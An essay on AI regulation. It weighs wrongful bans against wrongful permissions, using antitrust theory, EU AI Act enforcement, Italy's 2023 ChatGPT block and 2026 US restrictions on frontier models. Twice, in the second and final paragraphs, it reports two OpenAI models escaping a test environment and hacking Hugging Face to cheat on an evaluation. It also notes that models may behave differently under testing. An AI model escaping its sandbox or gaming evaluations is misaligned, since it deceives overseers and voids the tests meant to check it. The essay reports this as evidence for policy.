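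*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) examines why responsibility is harder to establish when several companies are involved. One company might supply a language model, another the software that ranks applicants, and the employer might set the minimum score for an interview. If men average slightly higher scores than women, a low minimum may let nearly everyone through, while a high one excludes far more women than men. A vendor's test of the ranking software would not reveal this unless the vendor used the employer's minimum score.

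The software may also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that fully controlled their emissions only when the software detected an official test. AI models may cheat on tests even if their developers don't intend it. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the evaluation. A high score from stolen answers is weak evidence of the ability the test was meant to measure, but the break-in revealed a dangerous ability that the score alone would not have shown.

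Safety evaluations of advanced models are less reliable than the CV test for sex discrimination in a hiring tool, where testers know what to look for and can compare two answers. To test whether a general-purpose model is dangerous, testers have to think of the danger first. If they don't find it, that may only mean that the test was too easy to pass or that they stopped too soon.

### European standards and staff

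The EU planned to give reviewers technical standards for high-risk AI. A system that meets these standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. Without such standards, an official has to decide what level of accuracy is appropriate for a hiring tool, and officials in two countries may well disagree.

The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. That standard covers how a company organises its work, so an inspector cannot use it to judge whether a particular hiring tool is accurate enough.

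The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI partly because the standards were not ready. For AI in regulated products such as machinery, it postponed them until August 2028. The delay shows that agreeing on what to measure can take longer than legislators expect. It is not evidence that European reviewers are inaccurate, because they have not started reviewing systems under these rules.

The Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models since August 2026. It can restrict access to a model and can fine a company simply for refusing to provide information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers should reduce mistakes caused by companies withholding evidence.

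The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff in July 2026. If each evaluation took six people two months, the unit could complete 36 evaluations a year, enough to check every monthly update of only three models. Its staff could be very accurate about the versions they examined and still know little about the versions people were using. The staff count doesn't cover the national authorities that will review most hiring tools.

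### Mistakes in applying a ban

Woodcock's budget model assumes that a ban stops everything it covers, but officials also make mistakes applying bans. New York's inspectors missed violations of a rule that mainly required them to look for documents. The fine for a first violation starts at $500 (*Designing for Ethical AI*, 2026). If inspectors notice about one violation in 18, an employer that breaks the law once and is inspected can expect to pay about $28.

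Courts have trouble with categories too. Carrier and Lemley complain that judges refuse to apply the per se rule to conduct in a slightly new form or a new industry, even when it easily fits an existing category. Lemley represented the plaintiffs in one of their examples, so the judge may have had better reasons than they acknowledge. But the disagreement between Judges Crenshaw and Lasnik over rent software shows that competent judges can classify very similar allegations differently.

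*Against The Sliding Scale* argues that the per se rule is a standard, because courts have to decide which kinds of restraint might have benefits. A merger ends competition between two firms more completely than a price-fixing agreement, yet courts ban only the agreement, since a merger may also make the firms more efficient. A judge who puts a new practice in the wrong category may therefore make the same economic mistake as one who misjudges its effects under the rule of reason.

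A statute can avoid much of this difficulty if it defines the category by something an inspector can observe, such as whether a program analyses voices. Finding the program is harder, because an employer can run it without telling anybody. Officials who review effects have the same problem, so a ban with an observable boundary should still be misapplied less often overall. It could, however, prohibit many harmless uses.

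Nobody has yet measured how accurately officials judge the overall effects of an AI system, and there is no reliable figure from antitrust to use instead. But AI regulators could measure part of their own error rate by giving reviewers 50 hiring tools that engineers had deliberately biased and 50 without that bias, then counting the mistakes. If reviewers missed 15 of the biased tools, their true miss rate would probably be between about 17 and 43 per cent. That range is wide, but it would be better evidence than a century of antitrust win rates, because the regulator would know which tools were biased.

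## Whether wrongful bans or wrongful permissions do more lasting damage

Even accurate reviewers will sometimes stop a harmless use or clear a harmful one. The error-cost calculation assigned each kind of mistake a fixed amount of damage per use, but a mistake that lasts 30 years does more damage than one corrected within a month. Easterbrook preferred permission in doubtful cases largely because he thought that wrongful permissions, unlike wrongful bans, correct themselves.

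### Easterbrook's argument

If a court clears a harmful practice, Easterbrook argues, the firm uses it to raise prices, the high prices attract competitors, and the loss to consumers shrinks as they switch. He concedes that this may take a long time, and sees the purpose of antitrust as speeding it up. If the court condemns a useful practice, other firms have to give it up too, because lower courts will follow the precedent. No competitor can bring the benefit back without breaking the law.

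He also thinks bans create their own supporters, such as companies that would lose business if the practice returned. And defendants stop explaining the practice's benefits. A manufacturer accused of setting minimum resale prices would rather deny it than admit it and argue that the prices helped customers. In *Monsanto* (1984), the government asked the Supreme Court to reconsider the ban on such prices. The Court declined, noting that the defendant had never asked the trial court to depart from the earlier cases. The ban lasted another 23 years.

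*The Easterbrook Theorem* (Wright and Mungan, 2021) uses Easterbrook's claim to work out how much proof a court should demand. In most civil cases, plaintiffs win if their account is more likely than not to be true. A simplified version of the paper's reasoning shows why that standard may be too low. A court should condemn a practice only if it puts the chance of harm above *G* / (*G* + *H*), where *G* is the damage from a false conviction and *H* is the damage from a false acquittal. A regulator without review switches from permission to a ban at the same point. If the two mistakes do equal damage, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a false conviction does three times as much damage as a false acquittal, the threshold is 75 per cent.

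The conclusion depends entirely on Easterbrook's assumption. In the first error-cost example, the threshold of proof was one third, well below the ordinary civil standard. Wright and Mungan defend the assumption only briefly and acknowledge that it is very difficult to test. They also leave deterrence out of this model, taking the amount of harmful and harmless conduct as given.

### Whether competition corrects monopolies

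Baker agrees that high prices attract competitors to markets that are easy to enter. But Easterbrook's argument also requires competitors to arrive often and quickly enough that wrongful permissions do less damage than wrongful bans, and Baker sees little reason to believe they do. Defenders of the claim cite General Motors, IBM, Kodak and Xerox, which all eventually lost their dominance. Baker replies that this generally took decades.

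Newcomers may stay out of a market because they expect prices to fall as soon as they enter. A dominant firm can also keep them out. An Ohio newspaper, the *Lorain Journal*, tried to protect its monopoly from a new radio station by refusing advertisements from businesses that also advertised with the station.

Cartels can be durable too. Baker cites a study of 81 international cartels convicted since 1990, which lasted more than eight years on average. Antitrust enforcement ended 80 per cent of them, so many would probably have lasted longer without it. The study included only cartels that the authorities caught, and may have missed some that collapsed within months.

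In *The Limits of Antitrust in the 21st Century*, Lambert (2020) takes a position between the two. He had earlier defended full review of minimum resale prices with Sykuta, and he still wants courts to minimise the total cost of errors and decisions. But he calls the claim that false convictions are systematically worse "too categorical", and wants courts to ask whether the market power is likely to last. If a dominant manufacturer signs exclusive contracts with most of a country's shops, its rivals may never sell enough to bring their costs down, so they cannot undercut it however much it charges. A new social network has a similar problem if everybody's friends use the old one. Lambert expects collusion to be short-lived, which is hard to reconcile with the 81 cartels.

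In *Antitrust Error Costs*, Hovenkamp (2022) argues that economists were already abandoning the theory behind Easterbrook's claim when Easterbrook made it. Empirical work was finding that models of imperfect competition described markets better than models in which competition nearly always wins. Hovenkamp also sees increasing evidence that American merger policy went wrong in the mid-1980s. If he is right, the wrongful permission of mergers has lasted about 40 years, longer than most of the antitrust bans that the Supreme Court later overturned. He adds that the error-cost framework survives mainly because firms that profit from weak enforcement promote it. That may explain the framework's popularity, but it is not evidence about which mistakes last longer.

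Easterbrook also counts the effect of precedent only for wrongful bans. But lower courts will follow a ruling that clears a harmful practice too, and the ruling encourages other firms to adopt it. Competition may wear down the first monopoly while the same practice creates new ones elsewhere.

A more recent article, *Errors in Antitrust Enforcement Matter More than You Think*, gives his side some support by arguing that regulators may greatly underestimate the benefits of useful conduct in markets that are already distorted. For example, if a firm charges €10 for something that costs €6 to make, each additional sale is worth at least €4 to society, and an analyst who counts only cost savings will miss this. But the gap between price and cost also makes harmful conduct worse. If the firm raises its price to €11 and loses ten customers who valued the product at €10.50 on average, society loses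 €45. If the product had cost €10 to make, the loss would have been €5.

How long each mistake lasts can easily change which one does more damage. Suppose a wrongful permission does €10,000 of damage a year and lasts eight years, like the average cartel in the study. A wrongful ban does €5,000 a year but lasts 29 years, the median for the broad antitrust bans that the Court later overturned or narrowed. The totals are €80,000 for the permission and €145,000 for the ban, so the ban is worse. If future losses count for 5 per cent less each year, the totals are about €65,000 and €76,000. But if a legislature lifts the ban after 15 months, as American authorities typically did with the AI restrictions they loosened, the ban does only about €6,000 of damage.

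### Which AI harms correct themselves

Competition can correct a wrongful permission when the buyer suffers the harm and notices it. If a program makes mistakes in a company's accounts, the company pays for them and will probably switch suppliers. The company is less likely to notice a useless hiring tool, because it never finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

The market gives much less protection to people who are not the software's buyers. Rite Aid chose the face recognition software for its shops, and the shoppers it wrongly flagged had no say. They could have shopped elsewhere, but only if they knew about the cameras. Retailers may well prefer software that raises fewer false alarms, since these waste staff time, but they have less reason to pay for the privacy of shoppers who never find out. More competition between vendors reduces the harm in Easterbrook's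 example, but here it may spread the harm, because it would also make the cameras cheaper and put them in more shops.

Some harms from a wrongful permission remain even after everybody agrees it was a mistake. A woman whose face is in a scraped database cannot change her face as she would change a password. With advanced AI, the clearest example is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. Anyone with a copy can run the model privately and try to remove its safeguards. A later ban could not recall the copies, though it could punish people for misusing the model.

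### How easily a legislature can lift a mistaken ban

Easterbrook was writing about judges, and even for judge-made bans he left out the role of Congress. Congress could have ended the ban on minimum resale prices at any time, and from 1937 it let states opt out. Legislatures write most AI bans and can correct them without waiting for a suitable lawsuit. Virginia's near-ban on police face recognition, for example, lasted a year.

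But a legislature may leave a bad law in place for decades. Congress extended its hacking statute too far in 1996, and it was the Supreme Court that narrowed it, 25 years later. The EU has not removed any of its AI bans, although they have applied for less than two years.

Whether anyone corrects a mistaken ban probably depends on who loses by it. Police forces that want face recognition back know what they lost and can easily reach the council. Illinois residents whom a well-tested therapy chatbot might have helped mostly don't know that it could have, while therapists have an obvious interest in keeping the ban. This is Easterbrook's point about constituencies, which applies to statutes at least as well as to precedents.

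If the Illinois ban expired after three years unless legislators renewed it, a mistaken ban would end even if nobody campaigned against it. But a deadlocked legislature could also let a useful ban lapse.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy provides some of the few measurements of what people lose when a government takes an AI tool away. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the software. It lifted the block about four weeks later, after OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, responded to its concerns. The order covered one service rather than a whole practice, but it took effect across Italy at once and did not apply in France or Austria, so economists could compare the countries.

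Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian programmers' output, measured in software releases, fell by about 50 per cent in the first two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT. They used data on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A release is a finished version of a program that others can install, and the figure covers only users who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day 2.4 per cent of these users published a release, and the block reduced this by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their output did not change significantly, and the effect on releases was no longer detectable over the next three working days.

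The two economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users and four working days on either side of the block. Overall output did not change significantly, but Italian users became about a third less likely to close an issue (which usually means fixing a reported bug) on a given day.

Less experienced users were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been holding beginners back. They cite a test in which ChatGPT got 52 per cent of 517 programming questions wrong and users overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time.

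Many Italians got around the block. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's country, rose suddenly, as did the use of Tor, a network that conceals users' IP addresses. GitHub's coding assistant, which also ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working, as did rival chatbots. The study therefore measures the effect of losing one product that people could partly replace. A ban on all AI coding tools would presumably have had a larger effect.

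Four days is also a short time in software development. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block until four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT reduced Italians' productivity by 6.4 per cent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. When it came back, their knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, rose by 9.6 per cent. In this study, beginners had gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, the opposite of Kreitmeir and Raschky's result. Perhaps beginners avoided some bad answers in the first few days of the block and missed the help later.

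Investors seem to have expected much worse. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian firms more exposed to the technology underperformed less exposed ones by around 9 per cent during the block. If investors value a firm at 20 years of profits, a month's profit is only about 0.4 per cent of its value. Unless much of the difference was chance, they must have feared a long block or stricter rules afterwards. A ban can therefore do damage simply because people expect it to last. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by the same economists, found that Italian financial analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the block than foreign analysts covering the same firms.

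These studies estimate the harm from the block but not what Italians gained in privacy, so they cannot show whether it was a mistake. They are also weak evidence about a permanent ban, which would give people time to find substitutes but might drive companies abroad. ChatGPT was much weaker in early 2023 than today's models, so a similar block would probably do more harm now.

### Option value

An irreversible decision has an extra drawback if better information is coming, because nobody can use that information to change the decision. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open.

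Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a new model. There is an 80 per cent chance that the model is safe, in which case publication will bring benefits worth 30 over the coming years. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is dangerous and will do damage worth 100. Another year of testing would show whether it is safe but would lose a year's benefits, worth 3. The developer could also keep the weights private and sell access through its own servers. To keep the example simple, this brings the same benefits as publication. If the model proves dangerous, the developer switches it off after a year, by which time it has done damage worth 10.

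| Choice | Model is safe (80%) | Model is dangerous (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 30 | −100 | 4.0 |
| Test for a year, then decide | 27 | 0 | 21.6 |
| Sell access, withdraw it if necessary | 30 | −10 | 22.0 |

Publishing now is better than never publishing, which is worth nothing, so a regulator who had to choose permanently between the two would allow publication. But waiting is worth 17.6 more than publishing now, and this difference is the option value of waiting. Selling access puts a possibly dangerous model into use immediately, but it is slightly better than waiting because the developer can withdraw the model. The regulator therefore needs to know how quickly someone could stop the damage as well as how likely the damage is.

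Waiting is valuable only if somebody learns something in the meantime. It is better than publishing now as long as the tests have more than a 12 per cent chance of giving an answer. But if a ban also stops the research, the regulator learns nothing during the year, and the value of waiting falls from 21.6 to 1.6. The regulator must also be willing to lift the ban once it knows the model is safe. If the chance that it would do so is below about 19 per cent, publishing now is better.

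People on both sides of the AI debate appeal to irreversibility because they disagree about which decisions are reversible. The precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which Kaivanto treats as the standard moderate version, applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage". In an essay on "radical optionality", LawAI argues that anyone who thinks AI could transform society should accept radical efforts to keep options open before it does.

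Kaivanto also quotes Adam Thierer, an advocate of "permissionless innovation", who would generally let innovation continue and says that problems "can be addressed later". That is reasonable if society can still reverse the permission. For opponents of regulation, the irreversible step is often creating the regulator. In May 2026 the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that later administrations would use even a well-intentioned regulatory choke point as a tool of political power. Delay can also cause permanent losses, since lifting a ban does not help a patient who has already died waiting for a drug it delayed. Irreversibility alone therefore does not favor either side, and legislators still have to compare how large and how likely the losses are.

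### The most advanced systems

Regulators have no long record of decided cases about the most advanced AI models, and no cases about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. A single mistake might be permanent, so they cannot safely plan to learn from a few bad outcomes. In 2026 American politicians proposed a ban, while the administration tried a form of review.

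Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

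The best argument for such a ban is that Congress could repeal it if it proved unnecessary, but perhaps nobody could regain control of an escaped superintelligent system. When the possible harm is that large, the error-cost formula favors a ban even if the harm is unlikely. But repeal would need both houses and normally the president's signature, and staff at a new department would have an interest in keeping the rules they enforce. Much also depends on the list of precursor traits, because a broad one would remove useful existing systems, as Reason's headline claims.

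A pause would preserve the option to decide later only if safety research continued. Some of that research requires studying advanced models, so Congress would have to decide which work to exempt. Congress also could not preserve that option on its own if developers in other countries continued their work.

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 relied on review, calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed mandatory licensing, which Just Security argued the administration could not lawfully have imposed without authority from Congress.

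The government soon went further. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the maker of the AI system Claude, to withdraw its two most powerful models. The company restored them on 1 July (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5.

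Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision entirely arbitrary. Apparently Amazon had reported a way around the model's safeguards, and the government acted without a formal testing process or agreed thresholds. Rozenshtein, a law professor, described a "standardless export letter". The legal basis was doubtful too. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that in May 2025 the Commerce Department had scrapped the rule that would have put model weights on the export control list.

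OpenAI then released its next model, GPT-5.6, to only a small set of American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this as a sign that the government was not singling out Anthropic. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner's list of open questions still included which models the framework covers.

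The Anthropic case shows how quickly a government can reverse either a ban or a permission when the developer controls the model. If the two models were harmless, customers lost 19 days of use. If they were dangerous, the government limited the damage but could not undo what users had already done with them. The withdrawal was possible because Anthropic had kept the weights, and an order to the company would have achieved very little if it had published them.

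But because the government published no thresholds, others could not learn much of what they might have from its review. Manne expects other firms and enforcers to learn from each decision, which they can do only if they know the reasons. OpenAI could not work out from Anthropic's experience what requirements its own model had to meet, and outsiders cannot tell whether either restriction was a mistake. Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that same month for a more orderly process. Under his proposal, the government could block a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

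Even an orderly review before release would come too late for some dangers. In 2026, two OpenAI models that were being evaluated broke out of their test environment and hacked another company. Only rules on development and testing can deal with that risk. If Congress paused the most dangerous kinds of development, an expiry date and an exemption for safety research would limit the loss from a mistaken ban. They would also make it more likely that Congress knew enough to let the pause end on schedule.
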